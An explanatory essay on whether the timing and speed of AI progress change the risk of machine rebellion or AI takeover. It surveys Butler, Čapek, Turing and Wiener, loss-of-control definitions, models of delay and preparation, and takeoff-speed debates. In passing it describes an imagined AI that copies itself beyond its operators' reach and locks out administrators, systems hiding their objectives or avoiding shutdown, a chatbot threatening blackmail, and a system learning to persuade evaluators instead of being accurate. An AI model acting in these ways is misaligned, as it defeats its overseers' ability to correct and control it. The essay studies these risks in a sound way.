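# How the pace of AI and robotics bears on the risk of machines rebelling

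## What it would mean for machines to rebel, and where time comes in

The idea that machines might turn on the people who built them, or take control of human affairs, is older than the computer. For much of its history it appeared mainly in satire and plays. Mathematicians began to discuss it as a practical possibility in the middle of the twentieth century, and researchers now study a version of it under the names "AI takeover" and "loss of control". People who dismiss the danger often do so because they think it is far off, and others reply that nobody can know how far off it is. Both sides assume that the length of time matters, but whether it does depends partly on which period they mean.

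### From Butler to Wiener

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler applied Darwin's *Origin of Species* to machinery. He argued that people were creating their own successors, improving machines daily and giving them a power of self-regulation that would one day serve them as intellect serves us. He expected machines to gain control without fighting, as people came to depend on them and more men each day spent their working lives tending them. Machines would keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and would treat them kindly because they would still need people to feed them, repair them and, above all, build new ones. Butler set no date for this outcome, which he called "simply a question of time".

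The violent version came from the Czech writer Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* opened in January 1921 and introduced the word "robot". Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* traces the word to *robota*, the forced labour of serfs. In the play, a company makes artificial workers out of a substitute for living tissue and sells them by the million, many of them as soldiers, until they seize the firearms, telegraphs, railways and ships and order one another to kill all mankind. With the factory under siege, the managers argue about the cause. Dr Gall, a scientist, confesses that he secretly made some robots more like human beings, and believes they now hate everything human. Busman, who keeps the accounts, works out that Gall changed only a few hundred, about one in a million, and blames "The number!" Robots outnumber people by at least a thousand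 to one because customers kept ordering them. The play thus offers two explanations for the revolt, what the robots feel and how many of them the factory has built. The managers had also counted on a safeguard, since the robots could not make more of themselves without a manuscript that the company held. This saves almost nobody, because the robots discover that they cannot reproduce only after they have won.

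Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, discussed the matter in two BBC radio talks in 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said that one should at some stage expect machines to take control, and referred listeners to *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had developed the ideas of the letter. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he addressed the objection, still raised today, that a computer can do only what its programmers order it to do. Turing accepted this but found little comfort in it, because the people giving the orders need not know what will follow from them. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote", and thought that if it came at all it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. He mentioned switching off the power at strategic moments as a way to keep thinking machines subservient, but thought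 that the species would feel humbled even so. His concern was with machines that think, whatever their shape, and he hoped that nobody would put great effort into making them look human, which he considered futile.

Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. He argued that people may in principle be able to understand anything a machine does, but the understanding may arrive long after the machine has finished. His evidence was modest. Checkers programs that learned from their own games could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. He relied more on everyday examples. A driver who sees the danger too late hits the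 wall, however good the brakes. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner, who learns from the unsaleable bottles that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener concluded that people should not use a fast machine they cannot interrupt unless they are sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire, and not "a colorful imitation of it". His grimmest example was a machine that learns to conduct nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points even though the country does not survive. In these examples, the harm comes from a badly stated purpose, a machine that is good at pursuing it, and people who react too slowly, not from malice.

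### What researchers mean today

According to LaBossiere's *Sci-Fi AI*, robots in fiction usually rebel either because people mistreat them or because a military system concludes that its creators are a threat and strikes first. (LaBossiere considers a rebellion far less likely than nuclear war or environmental collapse.) The first motive resembles human resentment, and the second resembles fear. The modern argument doesn't depend on either motive, and is much closer to Wiener than to Čapek.

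If a system chooses its actions by how well they serve an objective, then money, computing power and access to other systems will usually help, whatever the objective is. Staying switched on will usually help too, because a system that is off accomplishes nothing. A sufficiently capable planner may therefore acquire resources and avoid shutdown as means to an end, much as a chess program protects its queen without any feeling for it. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats "will AI hate humanity?" as the wrong question, because it makes the danger appear to depend on human-like hostility. The paper adds that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist people who intervene. What happens depends on the system, its objective and the constraints around it.

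A machine would not have to be conscious to rebel. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that an AI system must be conscious to pose a threat. Developers train systems to behave strategically, and that behaviour has its effects whether or not the systems are conscious.

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, gives an example. Researchers trained a program to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin was always in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, which looked the same as learning to collect coins during training. An AI can also learn the wrong goal because people reward a poor stand-in for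 what they want. In another experiment the report describes, human feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing evaluators that its answers were correct, but didn't make the answers more accurate.

The word is broad enough to cover both the coin program, which endangered nobody, and an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and ruin them, although nobody had intended it to send such messages.

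*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a narrower case that concerns researchers who worry about takeover. In their view, a system that works towards some outcome in the world has an incentive to hide its objective from people who would stop it, until they can no longer interfere.

An *AI takeover*, the modern form of the machine rebellion, would be AI systems gaining control over human affairs against people's will. There has been no real case. In an imagined one, a company's AI system manages computer networks for banks and power utilities. It copies itself onto machines that its operators cannot reach, locks out the administrators, and keeps running the networks for its own purposes despite every attempt to shut it down.

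"Loss of control" is a wider term than "rebellion". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* applies it to any scenario in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. That includes people releasing such systems on purpose, as well as AI systems slowly accumulating economic, cultural and governmental influence. Butler's letter described something like this slow accumulation, while Čapek's play depicted a seizure of power.

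The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for active loss of control. The systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed them where they have the access to do harm. Experts disagree about whether all three conditions will ever be met at once. Some think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others regard human extinction as a plausible result. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the existential risk is large or that there is none.

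### Robots, and a question from 2013

*Automation* means that a machine carries out steps fixed in advance, in conditions that people have arranged for it. A welding arm in a car plant repeats the same path all day, which works because the conveyor brings each car body to the same place. *Autonomy* means that a machine senses its surroundings, decides and acts without a person directing it. A driverless taxi that brakes for a child and then finds a way round a blocked street is autonomous in this sense, though the passenger still chooses the destination. An autonomous machine need not have unintended goals, but people have fewer chances to notice them if it does, which was Wiener's difficulty with the bottle factory.

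*Will robots take over the world?* (2013) is a University of Cambridge interview with three researchers. Daniel Wolpert, an engineer who studies how the brain controls movement, said that computers could beat chess grandmasters but no robot could match the dexterity of a five-year-old child. He likened robotics to computing in the 1960s, when expensive machines did simple, repetitive industrial work, and expected robots to become as common as smartphones. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, worried that computer networks might come to behave like a single brain with goals contrary to human welfare, and thought people should ensure that robots never become able to outwit them. Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist of robots, doubted the premise. She said that no machine had ever risen up and that the fear of robots arguably reveals more about people's fear of each other than about the machines.

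Richardson's point helps explain why the story appeals to people, but it does not answer the argument from unintended goals, which does not depend on the story. Much has also changed since 2013. For example, software now recognises speech and everyday objects well, whereas Wolpert said then that machines could not do so as reliably and flexibly as humans.

### Three timescales

When asked how soon machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence, Rees said that cheap machines could already do arithmetic faster than people and that computers had won at chess and in a television quiz, but that robots could not yet handle real chess pieces as skilfully as a child. Wolpert thought it highly ambitious to expect anything close to human creative intelligence within 50 years. He later said it was reasonable to worry about robots that design and produce robots more advanced than themselves. These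 remarks concern different things, which people still confuse.

The most common dispute is over the date at which AI reaches some stated level of ability. A forecast of that date is a *timeline*. Turing's thousand years and Wolpert's 50 are both timelines, though vague ones. Some arguments for the risk also include dates. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises an argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung, which starts from the premise that people could build systems capable of disempowering humanity by 2100. His further claims, that aligning advanced systems is extremely difficult and that misaligned ones would try to disempower people, do not depend on that year.

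*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, whatever the starting date. Capable AI could arrive next year and then improve over decades, or arrive in 2090 and improve within months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) ties takeover to rapid takeoff, in which the combined cognitive ability of AI systems comes to dwarf humanity's. Wiener's "time scales" are instead the speed at which a machine acts and the speed at which people can follow. A machine can act a thousand times faster than its operator without ever improving. In both cases, people may run out of time to understand what is happening and correct it.

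Another timescale is how long robots take to become capable, reliable and numerous. A robot may have the dexterity for a job but still fail too often to be left unsupervised, and even a reliable robot changes little while only a few dozen exist. This timescale affects what AI systems could do without people to do physical work for them, and in particular when AI could become *self-sufficient*, meaning able to maintain and copy itself if every human were gone. Neither Butler's machines nor Čapek's robots had reached that point. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thinks self-sufficient AI is plausible within five to ten years.

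Progress on one of these timescales need not bring progress on the others. A forecast that robots will stay clumsy until 2060 does not address worries about software in 2030, and brilliant software would not by itself put a working robot in any factory. The danger may depend on the date, the speed of improvement or the state of robotics without depending on all three.

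## Whether a later arrival makes the risk smaller

People who call a machine takeover remote usually mean that it is far in the future. They may be saying that it deserves no attention yet, or that machines will be less dangerous if they arrive later. Someone can hold either view without the other. A danger can be less urgent because it is decades away and still be just as serious when it arrives.

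### The argument from distance

Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version in a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars centuries from now, and crowding and pollution might then kill some of them, but nobody could do anything useful about that today. In his view, AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. Ng pointed out that the translation software of the time had processed far more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people did. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Higginbotham's (2016) *The Google of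 China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* reported that Ng repeated the Mars comparison at a conference the next year, but also expected robots to take people's jobs.

Ng claimed that the danger is far off and that nobody yet knows how to work on it productively. The second claim is harder to answer because it could be true even if the danger were fairly close.

Slow progress might make the outcome safer by giving people time to learn how to adapt. Russ Roberts, the host of EconTalk, suggested this in *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and Brooks, an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT, agreed. Brooks thought that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, might take hundreds of years. He also thought it absurd that people would wake up one morning to find an evil one, just as nobody builds a 747 in the backyard by accident. He expected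 merely disdainful systems to come first, then grumpy ones, then nasty ones, so people would notice and change course before a truly evil one appeared.

This is a better argument than saying only that the risk is far off, but it depends on early systems misbehaving where people can see it. A misaligned system with a reason to hide its aims would give less warning than one that misbehaved openly. The argument also depends on how many years separate the first real warnings from the serious danger, since three centuries of harmless software would teach people very little about dangerous systems. The length of that gap depends on how suddenly AI improves.

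Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Ng in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. The right time to start depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long a solution will take, which people cannot know in advance. Russell also thought Ng's Mars comparison was wrong, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already spending heavily on more capable AI. He compared this to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. In another version of the argument, from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which TIME retells, an advanced alien civilisation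 emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and gets an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

The asteroid comparison does not fully answer Ng's objection. Astronomers would know the asteroid's orbit and roughly what it was made of, so they could start on a deflection mission the same week, whereas an AI researcher in 2015 did not know what an advanced system would look like. Russell still had a candidate for useful early work, which was to replace what he called the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective. That model runs into Wiener's problem of the badly stated purpose, which researchers can work on without having a superintelligence.

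Later machines might also be safer without any such work, if greater intelligence brought better goals with it. Brooks had argued something similar, that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand that it was causing people problems. Russell accepted that the program might well understand this, but argued that it would have no reason to care, since the problems concern things that people left out of its objective. A self-driving car does not start refusing to go to certain addresses as it gets better at driving. If Russell is right, a later arrival makes machines safer only through what people do in the meantime.

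### A model of preparation

A later arrival lowers the risk per year. Suppose that AI capable of takeover is equally likely to arrive in any year of the coming century, and has a 30% chance of taking over when it does. The risk in any one year is then 0.3%. If it will instead arrive within the coming decade, the risk is 3% a year. The eventual risk is 30% in both cases, because the calculation leaves out any preparation people might make in the extra time.

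A simple model can add preparation. The figures in it are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Let the necessary safety work take an unknown number of years, with an average of 20. The simplest assumption is an exponential distribution, under which unfinished work always has the same chance, about 5%, of being finished in the next year. The chance that it is still unfinished after T years is exp(−T/20), which falls by half about every 14 years. Now suppose that AI arriving after the work is finished causes no takeover, and that AI arriving before then causes one 30% of the time. The risk at arrival is the product of the two:

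risk of takeover = 0.3 × exp(−T/20)

This gives about 29% for an arrival 1 year after 2026 (2027), 19% for 9 years (2035) and 12% for 19 years (2045).

T is the number of years people spend working on the problem, which can differ from the number of years until the machines arrive. If people begin only five years before the machines arrive, the risk is 0.3 × exp(−5/20), or 23%, whether the arrival comes in 2040 or in 2140. An arrival next century with such a late start is therefore about twice as dangerous as an arrival in 19 years with a start today. Ng would presumably reply that work done too early is less useful. That is reasonable, and the model can allow for it. If the first ten of the 19 years count for only half, the risk at arrival is 15%, compared with 19% if people skip those ten years, so waiting makes sense only if early work is almost useless.

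The model also assumes that more work will eventually solve the problem, and this assumption matters more than the exact average. An extra decade would add little if alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is so easy that developers who take ordinary care succeed whatever the date. It would also add little if nothing researchers try works. The date matters most between these extremes, where success takes long technical work that people might not finish in time. Suppose that half of the original 30% belongs to cases in which no amount of work helps. The risk is still 29% after 1 year, but it falls only to 25% after 9 years and 21% after 19. Someone who thinks one of these extremes is likely should expect the eventual risk to vary rather little with the date.

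Success might also require governments and companies to slow down together at the right moment, when AI systems are advanced enough to be worth studying but not yet able to do great harm. It is less clear that a later arrival helps with this. More years may bring more alarming incidents, which would make agreement easier, but developers who do not care about alignment may also take the lead in that time.

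### What else can go wrong in the meantime

Under the assumptions so far, waiting has no downside, and the best arrival date would be never. But a civilisation that waits remains exposed to other disasters, some of which a well-behaved superintelligence might prevent. Suppose these disasters have a 0.2% chance of happening each year.

| Years until arrival | Risk of takeover at arrival | Risk of another catastrophe first | Sum |
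|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 0.2% | 28.7% |
| 9 | 19.1% | 1.8% | 20.9% |
| 19 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 15.4% |
| 40 | 4.1% | 8.0% | 12.1% |
| 80 | 0.5% | 16.0% | 16.5% |

Adding the two risks slightly overstates the total, because it double-counts cases where both would occur. Waiting a year lowers the takeover risk by about 1.5 percentage points at the start (30 divided by 20) and by 1.5 × exp(−T/20) points after T years. Each year of waiting also adds 0.2 points of the other risk, so delay reduces the total until exp(−T/20) equals 0.2/1.5, at T = 20 × ln 7.5, or about 40 years. The total stays between 12% and 13% for any arrival between 30 and 50 years away, and most of the reduction comes in the first 20 years.

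How long delay is worthwhile depends heavily on the yearly risk of other catastrophes. If that risk is 0.02%, delay is worthwhile for 86 years. At 1% it is worthwhile for only eight, and at 1.5% or more it is never worthwhile. Two people who agree entirely about AI can therefore disagree about delay because one is more worried about engineered viruses.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AI deployment risk*, similarly weighed the one-off danger of AI against background danger, and was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent. The 40-year delay above also ends with a takeover risk of about 4%. Binder added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. If safety techniques make AI look safe enough to such people, spreading the techniques might not always reduce the risk.

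McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gives estimates for the trade-off. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. McAleese separates state risks, such as an asteroid strike, which build up for as long as the world stays vulnerable, from step risks, which come all at once with some event. Creating the first superintelligence is a step risk because afterwards either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned superintelligence can prevent most other existential catastrophes.

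McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The guess rests on loose reasoning that the risk should lie between two other estimates. With no alignment work at all, the risk might be 90% or higher. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk for the century at 10%, but his estimate already allowed for serious efforts to reduce it. McAleese then supposes that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so the problem would need roughly 50 years of research.

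The state risks are tiny by comparison. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the total natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, and nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. With other environmental damage, the total is about 0.003% a year, roughly 300 times smaller than the gain from a year of research. If these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating much risk.

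Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and for unforeseen or little-studied dangers of human making add up to about 8% for the century, close to the 10% for AI. These other dangers give the strongest argument for hurrying AI. If superintelligence comes first, people who survive its arrival will have its help with the other dangers, but if it comes last, they will have to face those dangers unaided and then AI as well. Hurrying also leaves less time for alignment research, however, which may cancel the benefit. McAleese would rather change the order by slowing the dangerous technologies and speeding up the protective ones, but admits that this needs a degree of coordination that may be hard to get. Without that coordination, delaying AI by another year may still be worthwhile, but delaying it by hundreds of years probably would not be.

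McAleese argues that rough guesses are good enough because the risks differ by orders of magnitude. That argument works for asteroids and volcanoes, but much less well for engineered pandemics. An 8% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.08% a year, and using that in the preparation model instead of 0.2% gives a best delay of just under 60 years. But the risk is unlikely to be spread evenly. If the tools for making a new pathogen become cheap in the 2030s, most of the danger may fall within a few years, and the best date for AI would shift accordingly.

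### Arrival in 2027, 2035 or 2045

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought (January 2026), compares three possible dates for the arrival of AI that has fully automated AI research and development. If this happens by the end of 2027, the world will look much as it did when they wrote, with no binding international agreements on such systems and little use of AI by governments. If it happens by 2035, people will have spent a decade getting used to AI of the 2026 level. If it happens by 2045, the United States and China will be about equally likely to be in the lead, and safety researchers will have had nearly 20 more years to think.

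Taylor and MacAskill expect the takeover risk to be lower on the later dates, partly because more money and more people will have gone into reducing it. The effective altruism movement, which has funded and staffed much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by roughly two to six, though Taylor and MacAskill note that a movement can also die out or drift from its goals. They also expect more progress in useful fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics. Finally, they expect AI to improve less abruptly if it arrives late. This matters because the most promising safeguards use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor and train stronger ones, which works poorly if the gap in ability is too large.

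Forethought's main reason for thinking an earlier arrival could be safer is that today's AI systems start by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them a deep understanding of what people value. That may make it comparatively easy to train them to act on those values. A system that had learned only by winning strategy games such as StarCraft would be much harder to teach. If AI arrives soon, it will probably be descended from today's systems, but by 2045 developers may have moved to systems without this advantage. Forethought still thinks the overall risk is quite likely lower if AI arrives later, but does not give a probability of takeover for each date.

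Deliberately delaying AI would bring only some of these benefits, so it would reduce the risk less than a late arrival that happened because AI is hard to build. Taylor and MacAskill expect slower improvement after a late arrival partly because both would have the same cause: each gain in intelligence is hard to achieve. If such gains are easy and a government holds back AI by law until 2045, the delay does not make them any harder. It may even let computing hardware accumulate, allowing a sudden jump. Either kind of delay would still give researchers more time.

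The authors also ask what the future would be worth if people did avoid a takeover. They multiply four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people seizes nearly all the world's resources, that no other catastrophe intervenes, that enough people with good values hold power, and that those people do not go wrong when they reflect on their values or bargain with others. Taylor's figures come to 0.21 for arrival in 2027 and 0.27 for 2035. MacAskill's come to 0.044 and 0.068. On these numbers, a future without takeover is worth roughly 30% to 50% more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, mainly because a sudden early arrival makes it easier for a few people to take control. It is worth less again in 2045, at 0.14 and 0.043, because the authors think that authoritarian governments would by then have more influence. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to about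 0.16, which narrows the gap without changing the order.)

This comparison can help people decide where to put effort. Someone who could cut the takeover risk by one percentage point in a 2035 scenario would have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in a 2027 scenario to do as much good. Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers who can start at once may well achieve this larger reduction. They doubt that donors can, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in so short a time.

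Taylor and MacAskill call their work a rough research note, and Taylor describes several of the inputs as "illegible guesses". Their estimates of the value of the future differ about fivefold, largely because Taylor gives a 57% chance that good enough values will hold power after a 2027 arrival and MacAskill gives 16%. Both expected the longest timelines to come out best, but after doing the calculations they no longer thought this was obvious. They wrote that they could easily have ranked the shortest timelines best if they had made the estimates on a different day. Even with such uncertain numbers, their method shows that a later date can lower the risk of takeover and still lead to a worse future, so the takeover risk alone is not enough to decide which date is best.

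### Counting the people alive today

The calculations so far have measured danger to civilisation. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) instead measures the life expectancy of people who already exist, and finds that the best delay is far shorter. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI takeover a respectable subject. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, which may kill the patient but is his only chance of surviving the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served people well might cure most of what kills them.

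His simplest model has two options, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

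Allowing the launch date to vary brings the model close to the one above. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe today, r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. For a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the best delay is 9.4 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the results for many other combinations, including these:

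| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow safety progress favours an early launch when the starting risk is moderate, because waiting barely reduces the risk. Very fast progress also makes the wait short, because the safety work is soon finished. The wait is longest when the risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

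With the preparation model's figures, a 30% takeover risk that falls by about 5% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of zero if a takeover kills everyone. The preparation model itself gave 40 years. The assumptions about AI are the same, but the harm from waiting is now ordinary deaths, at 2.5% of people a year, instead of civilisation-wide catastrophes, at 0.2%. Preparation lowers the takeover risk by at most 1.5 points a year, which is less than the death rate. Someone who counts only the living will therefore see each year of delay as a great loss, but someone who also counts future generations, who can wait but would be lost to extinction, will not. Bostrom acknowledges this and recalls his earlier argument that very long delays can be worthwhile on the second view if they reduce existential risk, but he leaves that analysis for future work. Even among the living, the best date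 differs from person to person, and the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom found Bostrom's paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom cannot disown the policy his calculations favour by saying he considered only one point of view, because Bostrom chose which point of view to publish first. Haggstrom also doubts that the model describes what living people want, because many of them care about future generations and few would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom does not mention consent.

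The objection about preferences has some force, though Bostrom tries a version in which people value additional years less the more they already have. Under his middle assumptions, which also discount the future and make life after a successful launch twice as good, a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year then justifies a delay of 8.4 years, compared with 6.7 otherwise. That is still not the flat refusal Haggstrom expects from ordinary people. If they would refuse, either their preferences take a different form or they do not believe they would get the 1,400 years.

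Another of Bostrom's results depends less on whose lives count. He suggests that safety work will go fastest after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help with the work. Progress might be very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slow after that. If so, Ng was partly right that work done long in advance is less productive, and the most valuable delay is a short one at that stage. Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which under many of the assumptions he tries means pausing then for months or a few years.

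But someone has to be able to pause at that moment, and Bostrom lists many ways an attempt could go wrong. Developers may carry on in secret or in less cooperative countries, a military exemption may move the work out of public view, or a pause called too early may leave people less willing to pause later. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no treaty and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. In early 2026 he could not tell which developer was ahead, and thought any lead amounted to a few months.

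## Whether a sudden rise in ability is more dangerous than a gradual one

A developer with a lead of a few months can pause for that long without falling behind. How much the pause helps depends on takeoff speed, which determines how far AI would otherwise advance in that time. Brooks's reassurance also depends on takeoff speed, since people can learn from merely disdainful machines only if the nasty ones take a while to follow.

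Researchers define takeoff speed, as distinct from arrival date, in different ways. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes takeoff as AI going from having little influence in the world to having overwhelming influence. It repeats the speeds in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for moderate, and minutes to days for fast. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures ability instead of influence. It defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. By this definition, takeoff could finish within a year while hospitals and courts were still deciding whether to use the AI.

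### The intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic reason to expect a fast takeoff. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

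Good's argument makes the loop plausible but doesn't establish how long it would run. Suppose that each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to k further improvements of the same size. If k is 0.9, the total, including the first improvement, is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, and then progress stops. If k is 0.99, the total is 100. If k is 1 or more, progress continues until an outside resource runs out. When k is near 1, a small change in it can therefore greatly change the total.

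Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who helped to found the study of AI alignment, made the best-known case for a sudden rise. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* frames the question as one of returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its existing intelligence to improve itself. Part of his evidence comes from evolution, which kept favouring larger brains in human ancestors over millions of years, which suggests that extra intelligence remained useful. He also compares AI to the first nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago. The physicists changed the reactor gradually, but an hour before it became critical (able to sustain a chain reaction), it was not doing a slightly smaller version of what it did afterwards.

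The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such arguments assume too much about growth. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. AI also depends on many components, such as search, computation and storage, and any one that resists improvement can hold back the rest. Cost and physics also limit growth, as they have limited the shrinking of transistors.

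Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds that a million artificial researchers are useful only if they can work on different things at once. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. AI experiments face a similar limit, since some computations must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but shortening each experiment requires faster chips or other advances. If the tools for dividing up research improve as quickly as the supply of researchers grows, the explosion goes ahead. If they improve more slowly, it may come later, or growth may only settle at a higher steady rate. Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion, but thinks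 its timing is much less certain than the standard models imply.

### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, that AI's abilities would probably rise gradually. He reasoned that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, someone will have very powerful AI that is already changing the world. For example, it might push economic growth to 50% a year some years before better AI pushes it to 100%.

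Under a test Christiano proposed, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas an economy growing at 3% takes about 23 years to double. Even a slow takeoff would be the fastest growth the world economy has ever had. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky replied that he was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, provided that an AI transforming the solar system over a few days could count as the first one-year doubling.

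*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses arithmetic to show that a rise that meets the test for slow could still feel sudden. Suppose that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, that human output stays at 100, and that AI output triples every year.

| Years before the first one-year doubling starts | AI output | Total output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 101 | 2% |
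| 3 | 4 | 104 | 7% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 20% |
| 1 | 33 | 133 | 50% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output takes it past double, so this counts as a slow takeoff. Three years before the end of that period, the economy just seems to be having a good year. If AI output quadrupled annually instead, the first one-year doubling would start when total output was 150, only 50% more than four years earlier, so the takeoff would count as fast. People on opposite sides of Christiano's line between slow and fast takeoff may therefore be imagining rather similar futures.

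The test also measures wealth, which is a poor guide to when people might lose control, because an AI system could gain the ability to break into computer networks before it has made the world richer.

### Reaction time

Speed could be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* argues that people need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response that is better than random. If AI makes important events happen too quickly for that, people lose meaningful influence over them, and a future that nobody is steering is likely to be bad for people.

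The comparison, like Wiener's, is with a car. A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers while the driver reacts plus the distance it covers while braking:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and good brakes (7 metres per second squared), a car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres before the driver brakes and 14 metres after. At 100 km/h the figures are 42 and 55. Perfect brakes would cut only the second figure, so the car would still travel 42 metres. An off switch is a brake in this sense, and having a better one does not help people who have not yet seen a reason to press it.

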